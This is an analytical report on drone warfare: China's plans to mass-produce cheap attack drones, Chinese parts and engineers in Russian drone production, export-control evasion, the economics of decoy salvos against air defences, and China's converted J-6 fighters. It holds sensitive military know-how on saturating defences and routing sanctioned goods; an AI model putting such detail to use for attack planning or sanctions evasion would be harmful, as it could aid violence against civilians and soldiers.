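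Attack drones need cheap engines as well as cheap bodies, because each attack destroys both. An army that fires 10,000 drones needs 10,000 more engines to replace them. Lu (2026), in *Manufacturers unveil low-cost small turbojet engine to support mass production of UAVs*, notes that small turbojets are still costly to make and burn a lot of fuel, while piston engines are generally cheaper but slower. In November, Chengfei Integration and a state engine maker presented the AEJ8, a turbojet with 80 kilograms of thrust, which they hope will bring the cost down. It may be meant for the CS drones.

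He Jun, a general manager in the Chengfei Integration group, said planned output was 10,000 drones a year, with a ceiling of 100,000, according to InternetUA. Sputnik published the same figures. Science and Technology Daily reported that normal output would be tens of thousands a year, with several lines running in parallel. The automated line is still under construction.

A car-parts company could easily build 10,000 drones a year. Over 250 working days, that is 40 a day, or one every 12 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Reaching the ceiling of 100,000 would be harder. If the lower figure assumes a single shift, running the line day and night all year would raise output only about fourfold, so the company would also need more lines or a much faster one. Russia was launching about 4,000 Shahed-type drones a month in August 2025. At that rate, 10,000 drones would last two and a half months and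 100,000 about two years.

Chengfei Integration gave its investors a much more cautious account. On 24 November, two weeks before the air show, it disclosed the first prototype of an unmanned aircraft in a stock-exchange notice, *新产品发布会的自愿性信息披露公告* (2026). The notice doesn't name the model, but it describes an expendable, mass-produced aircraft that uses a boosted launch and is built with car-making methods, which closely matches the CS drones. The company had no orders for it. Development, marketing and qualification work were unfinished, and the company could not predict how the aircraft would affect its earnings.

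This notice is the best evidence available on the project, because the company and its directors vouch for its accuracy. China lets listed companies keep state secrets out of their disclosures, but a company with a secret order could have said nothing about orders, and this one volunteered that it had none. The notice also makes the timetable hard to believe. InternetUA reports that Chengfei Integration hopes to begin mass production by the end of 2026, about five weeks after it had no orders and a prototype that had not been qualified. It might start up part of a line by then. The price, range and actual production rate are still unknown.

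The CS drones come closer than the Poly order to showing what China learned from Ukraine, because AVIC has at least explained what they are for. Defence Security Asia, the source for InternetUA's account, says the war was one of the programme's main influences because cheap attack drones there showed how expensive air defence can be. The team leader makes the same argument about missile prices but doesn't mention Ukraine in the Science and Technology Daily article, and air forces were using decoys to draw missiles long before 2022. The intention to build them by the tens of thousands seems to have emerged since then.

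### Attack drones at 3,000 yuan

A much smaller drone would match the price of the Poly order. FLYControl, a Chinese civilian company, makes a short-range attack drone for about 3,000 yuan ($450), according to ZeroHedge's *China Produces "Baby Shahed" Kamikaze Drones For $500* (2026). It supposedly flies 20 to 30 kilometres at about 200 kilometres an hour, and soldiers can launch it by hand or from a rack, perhaps inside a truck or shipping container. A million of them would cost about 3 billion yuan, less than a third of the market the Rainbow report expected for 2025.

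ZeroHedge, a financial blog, is a poor source, and it took the details from an X account called PLA Military Updates. ZeroHedge gives no price list, contract or test, and doesn't make clear whether the price includes a warhead. The price is believable for a bare airframe with a motor and simple electronics, since Ukrainian and Russian workshops build FPV drones for a few hundred dollars. The drone doesn't confirm that China can make larger Shahed-type drones for about $20,000 each, although ZeroHedge argues that it appears to. A Shahed needs a bigger engine, a much heavier warhead and navigation good enough for a flight of 1,000 kilometres or more.

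### How far each project has got

Other state companies are promoting cheap drones too. The Rainbow (CH) family was due to gain two low-cost models at the Zhuhai show, both designed for mass production, according to *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026). Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026) see the show as more for strategic signalling than for closing deals. Exhibitors therefore have a strong incentive to quote their highest production figures.

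*CASC Unit Launches Unmanned Systems Hub* (China eVTOL News, 2026) reported in September that a subsidiary of Rainbow's parent, the state space and missile group CASC, had opened a 1.2-billion-yuan ($178 million) base for unmanned systems in Beijing's Yanqing district. An open factory is firmer evidence than a display model, though it could be making large reconnaissance drones or mostly civilian ones.

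Documented contracts are for much smaller sums. A subsidiary of Guanglian Aviation, a listed parts maker, has agreed to sell 58.19 million yuan (about $8.6 million) of drone wing panels to a unit of AVIC, according to 第一财经's *广联航空：签订5819.2万元无人机机翼壁板组件销售合同*. The type of drone is not public.

In the table below, "announced" means a company, an official or a promoter has described the item in public. "Contracted" means a sale is documented. "Produced" would mean finished drones were coming off a line in quantity, and "fielded" would mean a military unit had them.

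| Item | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Poly Technologies order | Announced | A contract, or any sign of delivery |
| Liangping's car-style drone lines | Announced | Output figures, and a military buyer for any weapons |
| CS-200 and CS-500 | Announced, prototypes shown | A first order |
| Low-cost CH drones | Announced | A first order |
| FLYControl attack drone | Announced, weakly sourced | A price list or a buyer |
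| Guanglian wing panels | Contracted | The type and number of finished drones |

None of the attack drones has a documented buyer, and none can be graded as produced or fielded. The PLA might have bought some in secret, but a million would be harder to hide because they need warehouses, spare batteries and trained pilots. According to Defence Blog, which mentions footage of exercises, PLA units already seem to be practising with FPV and one-way attack drones, though an army could do that with a few thousand.

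## Chinese parts in the drones of both armies

Russia and Ukraine both use Chinese motors, cameras, radios and optical fibre in enormous quantities, although China's new cheap attack drones have no documented buyers. Estonian intelligence has estimated that China supplies 80 percent of the foreign components entering Russia's military technology sector, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Bloomberg put China's share of Russia's supply of technology under Western sanctions at nearly 90 percent in 2026, a figure repeated in The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine buys from many of the same factories, increasingly through other countries.

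### A Russian drone made of Chinese parts

In July 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the GUR, took apart a small Russian drone with a triangular wing like a Shahed's and reported that every component was Chinese. Russia uses the drone mainly as a decoy to overload air defences, but it can also scout or carry a warhead of up to 15 kilograms. TWZ's *New Russian Drone Made Completely Of Chinese Components* (2025) describes it as probably the first Russian drone built entirely from Chinese parts.

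Nearly half of the parts came from one company in Guangdong, CUAV Technology, including the flight controller, the navigation modules and the airspeed sensor. In October 2022 CUAV had announced restrictions on sales to both Russia and Ukraine to keep its products out of the fighting. Russia could have bought the parts from resellers, so the teardown doesn't prove that CUAV violated these restrictions. In 2023 Russia presented a vertical take-off drone as its own design, but the GUR identified it as a CUAV model on sale on AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site.

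The GUR is Ukraine's military intelligence agency, and TWZ could not verify its findings. A second drone of the same type contained two parts of unknown origin. A Chinese circuit board may also carry non-Chinese chips. The V2U, another Russian drone that the GUR examined, had a Chinese minicomputer with a module from the American company Nvidia. The safest conclusion is that Russia can now get nearly every module for a simple fixed-wing drone from Chinese manufacturers. By contrast, an earlier Shahed that the GUR took apart had dozens of American components.

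### Chinese engineers and Russian factories

Bloomberg found closer cooperation in the internal documents of Aero-HIT, a drone maker in Khabarovsk in Russia's far east. Another Russian company and a trade zone in the Chinese city of Harbin began talks in late 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *China helped build the drones now hitting Ukraine*. In 2023 engineers from Autel Robotics, one of China's larger drone makers, began helping the Russians adapt the EVO Max 4T, a civilian quadcopter that had proved hard to jam in combat. The aim was to build it in Russia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Chinese companies help Russia produce drones for war* (2025).

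Aero-HIT's main product is a simpler FPV drone, the Veles, which cost $1,000 in a March 2024 order. The company claimed it would be able to make 10,000 drones a month in 2025. Even at that rate, it would supply less than 2 percent of the 7.3 million FPV drones that Russia reportedly plans to build in 2026, so the engineering help matters more than the number of drones.

Autel denies any ties to Aero-HIT and says it broke with Russia in February 2022. Bloomberg's documents show Autel engineers in contact with the Russians again by late 2024, with production plans continuing into 2025. A complete break is hard to believe, though some engineers may have acted without the company's approval.

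Reuters reported in September 2025 that Chinese specialists had visited Kupol, a state-owned Russian weapons maker, more than half a dozen times since the spring of 2024. They worked on a flight-control computer and were due to work on a new drone, the GA-21, according to UNN's *Chinese drone experts worked with sanctioned Russian arms maker*. European officials believe the GA-21 is a version of Iran's Shahed-107. Kupol already builds the Garpiya, a Shahed-type drone with a Chinese engine. Russia uses about 500 Garpiyas a month, according to Ukrainian figures in Ukrainska Pravda's *Chinese experts helped Russia develop Shahed-style attack drone* (2025).

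Invoices and bank statements showed that Kupol also received more than a dozen finished one-way attack drones in 2024 from a Chinese company, Sichuan AEE, through a Russian intermediary, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. The Ukrainian news site Babel reported that the drones had protection against jamming and that Chinese experts assembled drones at Kupol, trained its staff and visited a Russian test range.

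China's foreign ministry told Reuters that the country was "never providing lethal weapons to any party in the conflict" and that it strictly controlled dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Most of the trade is consistent with the first claim if parts don't count as weapons. The AEE drones would contradict it if the invoices are genuine, although a dozen looks more like a batch for testing than a supply of arms. AEE did not respond to Reuters.

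A Chinese state-owned firm allegedly sent Russia 46 tons of carbon fibre, enough for 1,300 attack drones, which would make it harder for Beijing to blame such cases on private companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *China says it didn't start the war*, reports the shipment alongside Beijing's denial of involvement. These cases show that the Chinese leadership has either tolerated a good deal of this help or failed to stop it, but they don't prove that it ordered the help.

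### Optical fibre and its price

A fibre-optic drone uses up its cable in a single flight, so an army that flies thousands of them needs a steady supply of fibre. In April 2025 a Ukrainian drone attack stopped production at Russia's fibre plant in Saransk. Russia has since imported all its fibre from China, according to a Russian telecoms executive cited by Nordsint, an investigative group that worked with the Russian exile outlet The Insider. In 2025 Russia took 10.5 percent of the world's optical fibre output, up from no more than 1 percent in any earlier year.

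When Nordsint posed as a Russian military buyer in early 2026, a company in Hangzhou offered it 500 spools of optical fibre, each 50 kilometres long, at an average of $27.80 per kilometre. Each spool would cost $1,390, more than a Veles drone costs. A broker told Nordsint that the price had jumped from $13 to $30 per kilometre over the Chinese new year holiday, and that an offer might last only ten minutes before another buyer took the stock. In March, Oleksii Babenko, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, was paying $700 for a 35-kilometre coil, or about $20 per kilometre.

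A 20-kilometre coil of optical fibre now costs $400 to $600, as much as a simple FPV drone, so fibre is no longer a cheap way to avoid jamming.

Chinese customs recorded 527,865 kilometres of optical fibre exports to Russia in August 2025 and 116 kilometres to Ukraine, according to Washington Post figures that Nordsint cites. If each drone uses 20 kilometres and none of the fibre went into telephone networks, that is enough for about 26,000 Russian drones and five Ukrainian ones. Ukraine was flying far more than five fibre-optic drones a month, so most of its fibre must have come by other routes. Hongan, a manufacturer in Shandong province that offered fibre to Nordsint's supposed Russian buyer, has also shipped it to Ukrainian companies, including a weapons maker.

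### Ukraine's dependence on China

In early 2024 Ukraine bought nearly 90 percent of its foreign drone parts directly from China. Between January and August 2026 the share was 28 percent, according to Ukrainian customs data in ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), an Associated Press story. Many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China, so the real fall is smaller.

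Ukraine has made some progress in replacing Chinese parts. Three years ago Vyriy bought nearly 90 percent of its attack-drone components from China, and it now gets 70 to 80 percent from Ukrainian makers. Local suppliers can also change a part within days, while a foreign supply chain may take months. But components made in Ukraine can still contain Chinese materials. Ukraine assembles batteries from imported cells and winds motors with imported magnets and copper. Thermal cameras are even harder to make without China. Ukrainian firms design them but import the sensors and the lenses, which need germanium, an element that China has in abundance. An executive at the camera maker Odd Systems said that if China stopped supplying them, "we are blinded".

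Oleksandr Yakovenko, who founded TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, thinks replacing all Chinese parts could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut production by a similar share. With costs that much higher, a fixed budget would buy only 37.5 percent fewer drones, so he must also expect shortages. A 60 percent cut would reduce Ukraine's 2026 output of 8 to 9 million FPV drones to about 3.4 million, not far above what its army received in 2025. Ukraine would still have a large drone force, but Russia could produce twice as many drones.

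The European Union has also accepted that Ukraine can't do without these parts. In August 2026 it reportedly gave Ukraine an exemption to buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

Charles Clover and three colleagues described the competition for parts in a January 2026 Financial Times article, which the Hoover Institution lists as *Russia, Ukraine and the race for Chinese drone components*. Yakovenko told them that Chinese suppliers schedule factory visits so that Ukrainian and Russian customers never meet, according to Орлонская's *Russia and Ukraine are competing for the same Chinese drone components*. Some suppliers bring the two delegations in through different doors, according to razomua.media's *China's drone hub*.

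The visiting arrangements by themselves suggest that suppliers want to keep both customers, although DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026) concludes from the investigation that Beijing is firmly on Russia's side. A Financial Times finding is better evidence of a tilt toward Russia. Wang Dinghua, who owns a drone-parts company in Shenzhen, took a 5 percent stake in Rustakt, a sanctioned Russian company that mass-produces FPV drones, according to UAS Vision's *Chinese Businessman Takes 5% Stake in Sanctioned Russian Drone Maker*. He is a private investor, though, and nothing published shows that the state asked him to buy the stake.

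### Export controls from 2023 to 2026

China temporarily restricted exports of long-range civilian drones in 2023, citing the war. On 1 September 2024 it replaced some of those limits with a ban on exporting any civilian drone for military or terrorist use (Wu, 2024, *China is banning the export of drones*). It also put infrared cameras, target-marking lasers and precise motion sensors on its control list. Soldiers can use almost any camera drone, and China still exports millions of drones a year, so in practice the ban must depend on what the buyer says the drone is for.

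In June 2026 customs officials began requiring more technical detail about drone shipments, including goods similar to controlled ones, according to MLex's *China customs administration issues drone-export declaration requirements* (2026). Much broader rules took effect on 18 November. The commerce ministry, the customs administration and the PLA's Equipment Development Department issued them jointly, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The PLA therefore has a formal say in which drone parts leave the country.

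Exporters now need a licence for specialised autopilots, for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more, and for turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust (about 41 kilograms). *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) lists these thresholds and a lighter procedure for drones that fly for 30 minutes to three hours and can cope with strong gusts. Many FPV drones fly for less than half an hour and would fall below both limits. The rules also cover radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft, a capability that swarm operators need.

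China now requires an export licence for some of the engines used in Russia's jet-powered Shaheds. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, thanked China and called the rules "a start". They don't cover navigation modules, the servos that move a drone's control surfaces, or the Chinese-made antennas that help Shaheds resist jamming, according to Militarnyi's *China Restricts Exports of Drone Components* (2026). The engine rule may also have come too late. Russia now builds its own version of the jet engine made by the Chinese company Telefly, though it still relies on Chinese parts, according to UNITED24 Media's *Chinese Jet Engines Gave Russia’s Geran Drones a Deadlier Upgrade*. Vivdych's *Ukraine listed a Chinese Telefly jet engine in a Russian drone* (2026) notes that Telefly was not on American, EU, British or even Ukrainian sanctions lists in late November.

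The controls seem to have hurt Ukraine more than Russia, although they formally treat the two countries alike. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had cut drone sales to Ukraine while continuing to supply Russia. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* argues that the restrictions slow Ukraine's production while Russia works with China to speed up its own. Ukrainian companies still get Chinese parts, but they have to use intermediaries, which delays delivery and raises the price.

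Russian buyers get round the rules mainly by having goods falsely described, routing them through third countries and using little-known trading companies. One Chinese exporter shipped more than $10 million of goods to Russia in three months of 2025, all declared as bicycles and bicycle parts. A man claiming to represent the exporter later offered Nordsint fibre for drones. Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026) reports that Harxon exports its satellite-navigation antennas to Russia as farm equipment and admitted working with the Shahed factory at Alabuga.

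Nordsint's invoices prove that Chinese companies were willing to sell to someone who openly claimed to be buying for the Russian military, but not that the goods were delivered. Several of the sellers don't appear in recent Russian customs records. Still, their willingness to sell is enough to make Beijing's claim of strict control hard to accept.

### What China gains

China's direct income from this trade is small for a country of its size. Russia imported $1.9 billion of high-priority dual-use goods from China in the first half of 2025, according to CEPA. That was about 0.1% of China's total exports in those months.

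The effect on drone-part makers is probably much larger. The roughly seven million FPV drones that the two armies used in 2025 needed about 28 million motors. China's civilian output of roughly 6 million drones would have needed 24 million, if all were quadcopters. Ukraine makes some of its own motors, and nobody has published a count of how many came from China. But if China supplied most of the 28 million, the war has nearly doubled demand for small drone motors. Factories that expanded to meet that demand could later supply the PLA.

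China also gains leverage. "They could direct more material to Russia while restricting supplies to the West," a RUSI researcher told the Associated Press. Beijing could pressure Russia too, because Russia has few other suppliers. But each new restriction gives Ukraine and its allies a stronger reason to build their own factories, as Vyriy's suppliers have done. China's leverage over Ukraine is probably strongest in sensors, magnets and battery cells, which are the hardest parts to replace.

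The PLA may benefit most from learning how Chinese parts perform under jamming. Chinese specialists have worked on Russian flight-control computers and visited a test range, so they could have learned which designs fail. Several types of Russian long-range drone have carried Chinese mesh radios, which let drones relay signals to one another and keep the network running when some are shot down. A swarm would need similar links. No published document shows suppliers passing such data to the PLA, but military-civil fusion gives them a way and a reason to do so, and Russia could share its own data at joint exercises.

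At least one Chinese company has designed a product to counter drones used in the war. Ubeesky, a camera maker in Nanjing, offered targeting cameras to Nordsint's supposed Russian buyer and also sent a presentation on an AI-guided interceptor drone it was developing. The presentation listed the Shahed and its Russian version, the Geran-2, among the interceptor's main targets. The company denied selling to Ukraine and called the subject "so sensitive".

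## Drones as decoys

Decoy drones work because air defence crews usually see a target only as a moving point on a radar screen, with a speed, a height and a rough size. On that screen, a $2,500 drone can look much like a $60,000 one. Switching on another radar for a better look can reveal the crew's position, because an enemy with suitable receivers can trace the radar's powerful radio signal. The crew may let a real weapon through if it waits, but firing leaves it with one fewer interceptor for the next target.

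### Azerbaijan's An-2s

In 2022 the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, described how Azerbaijan had turned old An-2 transport planes into pilotless decoys for its 2020 war with Armenia. The An-2 is a slow Soviet biplane, designed in the 1940s and often used for crop-dusting. Azerbaijan flew them into range of Armenian air defences. According to Ditter's summary of the article, the aim was to make Armenian crews turn on their radars or open fire, which exposed their positions to Azerbaijani counterfire.

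For the decoys to work, Azerbaijan also needed sensors that could pick up the radar signal or the missile launch, and a weapon close enough to strike before the Armenians moved. Without these, it would only have lost an old plane and used up an Armenian missile. It did not need AI, because the An-2s did not have to communicate or divide up tasks. Israel had already used drones to provoke Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon in 1982. The PLA could have learned all this from those two conflicts, without the war in Ukraine.

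### Russia's mixed salvos

Russia launches large numbers of decoys alongside its attack drones and missiles. Its main decoy is the Gerbera, a light Shahed lookalike built largely from Chinese parts. According to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026), some Russian decoys carry reconnaissance equipment that helps locate Ukrainian radars and guide the attack drones behind them. Others carry warheads, so an air-defence crew that correctly identifies a Gerbera still can't be sure it is harmless.

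On the night of 30 October 2025, Russia launched 653 drones and 52 missiles. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of the drones Russia used that month were decoys. At that rate, about 260 of the drones launched that night would have been decoys. The drones kept radar operators, gun crews and interceptor pilots busy while the missiles, which carried much larger warheads, approached.

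The share of decoys has stayed fairly steady. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 5,131 long-range drones that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 percent were decoys. Militarnyi reported an estimate of 30 to 40 percent for May 2026.

Ukraine's success against these drones has varied more. It stopped 98 percent of them in February 2025 but only 80 percent in October, according to figures quoted by the trade site Unmanned Airspace. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) reports that the rate recovered to 90.1 percent in June 2026, then fell to 86.8 percent in July, when Russia was using more of its faster jet-powered models. In November Russia launched 6,421 drones and Ukraine downed about 82 percent, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks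 in Russia* by the private analyst Owl Insight (2026).

These rates are hard to interpret because they include decoys. In December 2025 Ukraine stopped 81 percent of the drones and 987 got through, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. If all 987 were strike drones, Ukraine stopped only 68 percent of the strike drones. But the defence was doing better than the 81 percent rate suggests if crews recognised some decoys and let them pass.

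A bigger attack does not always get a larger share of its drones through. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Ukraine stopped 93 to 96 percent of the drones in the major strikes of 15 June and 2 and 6 July 2026, a higher share than its average for either month. Saturation depends on how many targets arrive in one place at one time, so several hundred drones spread across a country the size of Ukraine may never saturate any single defence.

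### When the attacker gains

A Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. At the midpoints of those ranges, a salvo of 60 Shaheds and 40 decoys would cost $3.7 million. The decoys would account for $100,000 of that, or less than 3 percent, while making up 40 percent of the targets.

Suppose a Patriot missile costs $4 million and an interceptor drone $3,000. A single Patriot costs more than the whole salvo. If the defender fired one at each drone, it would spend $400 million, over a hundred times what the attacker spent, including $160 million on decoys. Both prices are round figures, but doubling or halving either would not change the result much.

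With one interceptor drone per target, the defender spends $300,000, about a twelfth of what the attacker spends. Interceptors often miss, but the defender could use 12 on each target before spending more than the attacker. Ukraine produced 1,500 interceptors a day in January 2026, or nine for every drone Russia launched at December's rate. A $2,500 Gerbera decoy still costs slightly less than the $3,000 interceptor used against it, but decoys on their own would do little damage.

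A defender deciding whether to fire has to weigh the value of the likely target as well as the price of the weapons. With 60 percent of the drones armed, firing a $4 million missile at an unidentified one pays off only if the likely target is worth more than about $6.7 million, even assuming that armed drones and missiles never miss. For a $3,000 interceptor the threshold is $5,000, less than the value of almost anything Russia would aim at. A defender with cheap interceptors can therefore shoot at every drone and avoid most of the trouble of telling decoys from weapons.

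Jamming changes the result even more because a jammer doesn't run out of ammunition. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the attack drones on some nights, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

Ukraine keeps its best interceptors for the most advanced missiles and uses cheaper methods against drones and cruise missiles, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*. This makes it unlikely that decoys have used up many of Ukraine's Patriots, but Ukraine is still short of them. In April 2026 it stopped only 17 percent of ballistic missiles, down from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) links the fall to heavy use of Patriots in the war with Iran. Decoys are most useful against defenders who use expensive interceptors on cheap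 drones, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks American, Israeli and Gulf forces relied too much on this approach in that war.

Russia has responded to interceptor drones with faster, jet-powered drones, a contest that *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) follows through 2026. The Geran-4, a jet-powered descendant of the Shahed, can reach about 500 kilometres an hour, according to CSIS, roughly twice the top speed of the propeller model. Ukraine's General Staff reported that in one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and neutralised 91 percent of the other drones. According to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), 255 jets and only about 70 other drones got past.

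*Fewer targets, more waves* (Vivdych, 2026) reports an Institute for the Study of War assessment that Russia can partly shift from spreading out its missiles to concentrating them on fewer targets, because fast jet-powered drones get through more reliably. But the jet engine makes each drone more expensive, so the trade is probably less favourable for Russia when a Ukrainian interceptor drone hits one.

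### What Chinese authors took from this

Chinese writers generally see deception and saturation as jobs for swarms. A 2022 article in the journal *Command, Control, and Simulation*, which Ditter surveys, lists jamming and tactical deception among the naval missions best suited to drone swarms. Wu Minwen, a PLA senior colonel and professor, argues that a swarm of thousands could lose hundreds of drones and still be able to fight. Russia has achieved much of the same deception and saturation with drones that fly fixed routes.

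The PLA seems less sure about the cost argument. In March 2026, the same month its theorists were writing about "winning by quantity", a PLA Daily commentary said that unmanned warfare "does not necessarily reduce" the material costs of war, citing multi-million-dollar American drones. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* takes this as a sign that parts of the PLA are playing down what cheap drones have done in Ukraine. But it is only one commentary, and AVIC's plan to use up an enemy's missiles with CS-200s suggests otherwise.

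Some Chinese confidence in saturation comes from much older American work. A 2019 article in the People's Daily said that the Aegis defence system could not cope with drone swarms in US simulations, and the 2022 ordnance article said that 2.8 out of eight drones would get past a destroyer.

The original study appears to be *UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a master's project by eight students at the Naval Postgraduate School. The students modelled the attack in an Excel spreadsheet and ran the model 500 times. Their main result was an average of 3.82 hits from eight drones, not 2.8. The figure of 2.8 appears in a Military.com article, *U.S. Navy Plans to Fly First Drone Swarm This Summer* (2016), which attributes it to the 2012 paper. The Chinese authors may have taken it from there or from another retelling.

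The model illustrates saturation well. Its guns had only seconds to fire, enough to shoot down just under four drones on average when eight attacked and about four when ten attacked. Adding two drones therefore added about 1.6 hits. That is close to the 1.8 that two drones would average if neither were shot down, since the students gave each surviving drone a 90 percent chance of hitting. Half the drones had human pilots and half were pre-programmed, so they were not a swarm.

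The result can't be safely extended to larger attacks or to today's ships. The students assumed that the crew would detect the drones too late to use missiles or the main gun, and that the ship's jammers would not work against them without major changes. To keep the study unclassified, they used placeholders based on public data and guesswork for many of the other values, including the guns' chances of hitting. They also placed the ship alone near a busy coast, where it is hard to defend.

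If the guns could never stop more than four drones, an attack by 14 would score about nine hits. A US warship has since destroyed 14 drones in a single attack by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, according to the defence news site Warrior Maven. The site also describes newer ship defences, such as lasers and better jammers. The Houthi attack isn't a fair test of the model, because the ship could use missiles and the drones may not have arrived together, but it does show that the 2012 numbers are of little use for predicting the outcome of a different fight.

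The students wanted to know which improvements would help most. Extra rapid-fire guns cut the average number of hits from 3.82 to 2.50, and better jamming brought it down to 1.56. Adding launchers for the ship's own decoys, to mislead drones homing in on its radar, reduced it to 1.12. The full package would have cost almost $2.9 billion for 62 destroyers over 12 years, so even a successful defence would have cost far more than the drones.

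### China's converted J-6 fighters

China already has hundreds of pilotless aircraft that could use up an enemy's missiles. In March 2026 the Reuters journalist David Lague reported that China had stationed 200 or more retired J-6 fighters, converted into drones, at six air bases near the Taiwan Strait. The J-6, a supersonic jet derived from the Soviet MiG-19, entered Chinese service in the 1960s. J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, an American think tank, estimated the number at the bases from satellite images and other open sources. He thinks China has converted more than 500 J-6s in all.

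Dahm expects the J-6s to fly into targets in the first hours of a war, much like cruise missiles. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that their key purpose was to exhaust air defences in the first wave. At an air show in Changchun in September 2025, an information board beside one listed its possible uses as an attack aircraft or a training target for pilots and air defence crews. The air force would have little reason to line up 200 training targets at bases so close to the Strait, though some of the 500 may well be targets.

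The other two readings are compatible, and Dahm himself expects the attack to overwhelm air defences. A Gerbera is a good decoy only while the crew can't tell what it is. A J-6 is effective even when the crew recognises it, because several tonnes of jet aircraft will do serious damage wherever it comes down, even without a warhead. The defender has to either shoot at it, in which case it has worked as a decoy, or let it hit as a weapon.

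Peter Layton, a retired Australian air force officer, told Lague that small interceptor drones, the cheapest of Ukraine's defences, would be ineffective against the J-6s, which "would need a proper expensive missile". At $4 million per missile, firing one at every J-6 near the Strait would cost $800 million. China would lose retired aircraft and the money spent converting them, a figure it has not published.

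But China can do this only once, because it stopped building J-6s decades ago. Russia, by contrast, planned to make about 50,000 decoys in 2026 alone, according to Frontliner. Asia Times describes the conversions as part of a shift toward mass attrition and questions whether China could sustain it. Old jets also need runways and maintenance, and Dahm notes that the nearest bases would be vulnerable to counter-attack, which is one reason to launch all the J-6s early.

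*Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* lists the conversions among the signs that the PLA remains committed to AI-enabled swarms. The J-6 is weak evidence of this, because the Changchun board mentioned an automatic flight control system and terrain-matching navigation, which would let each aircraft follow its own route, but nothing that would let a group of aircraft divide targets among themselves.

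The idea is also much older than the war in Ukraine. The drone version first flew in 1995, according to the same board. The Aviationist's *China's Legacy J-6 Converted Into UAV Shown Publicly for the First Time* (2025) reports that a display at the 2018 Zhuhai air show described plans to convert the J-6 and three other retired types. The war could have influenced how many J-6s China converted and where it put them, but no Chinese planner has publicly linked those decisions to Ukraine.

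## Drones as scouts and strike weapons

Along the front, small drones both find targets and attack them. An attack usually starts with a scout drone, often a camera quadcopter, watching a stretch of ground until its pilot sees a vehicle or a group of soldiers. The pilot passes the position to a command post, which sends FPV drones or calls in artillery. The scout or another drone stays overhead to see whether the attack worked. If a shell lands 50 metres short, the gunners can correct the next one, and if a damaged vehicle can still move, another FPV drone can attack it.

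Armies call this sequence a kill chain. Artillery observers did the same work from hills, balloons and aircraft in the First World War. Cheap drones let even a small unit keep watch from the air for much of the day, often with its own attack drones ready nearby. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Buzzard (2026) describes Ukrainian command posts that combine drones, jamming, artillery, intelligence and data in a single battle. The account draws on more than 30 trips Buzzard made to Ukraine as head of the American and NATO assistance commands.

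*Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025) cites a January 2025 Chinese state media account of two Russian quadcopters destroying a Ukrainian tank in the Zaporizhzhia region. The first dropped a grenade that tore open the tank's protective mesh, and the second attacked through the hole. Two pilots could coordinate such an attack by talking to each other, without a drone swarm.

### The kill zone

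Drones overhead make it hard for an army to gather troops or vehicles for an attack without the other side noticing. Military writers call such a battlefield "transparent". RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* attributes the difficulty of achieving surprise to pervasive sensors and networks.

Attack drones endanger troops and vehicles as far behind the front as they can fly. In October 2025 vehicles could barely move within 15 kilometres of the front, and infantry had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* by Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general. By 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*, Ukrainian commanders were describing a "kill zone" 20 to 25 kilometres deep on each side of the line, or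 40 to 50 kilometres wide in total.

A few drone strikes a day can close a road to supply vehicles. In July 2025, a Ukrainian soldier cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that Russian drones were striking two or three vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk. The strikes forced Ukrainian troops to bring up supplies on foot.

Russia has largely replaced massed armoured assaults with groups of two or three men, some of whom hide from thermal cameras under special blankets. These groups get through because Ukrainian positions can be a kilometre apart, so the battlefield is not fully transparent. But in the first quarter of 2026 Russia lost an average of 316 soldiers for each square kilometre it captured in Donetsk region, up from about 120 a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press.

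Drones' share of casualties in the Ukraine war rose from under 10 percent to 80 percent in four years, according to a Reuters report summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026). Early in the war, artillery caused about 80 percent. In October 2025, OSW estimated that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties and accounted for nearly 85 percent of the targets Ukraine destroyed at the front.

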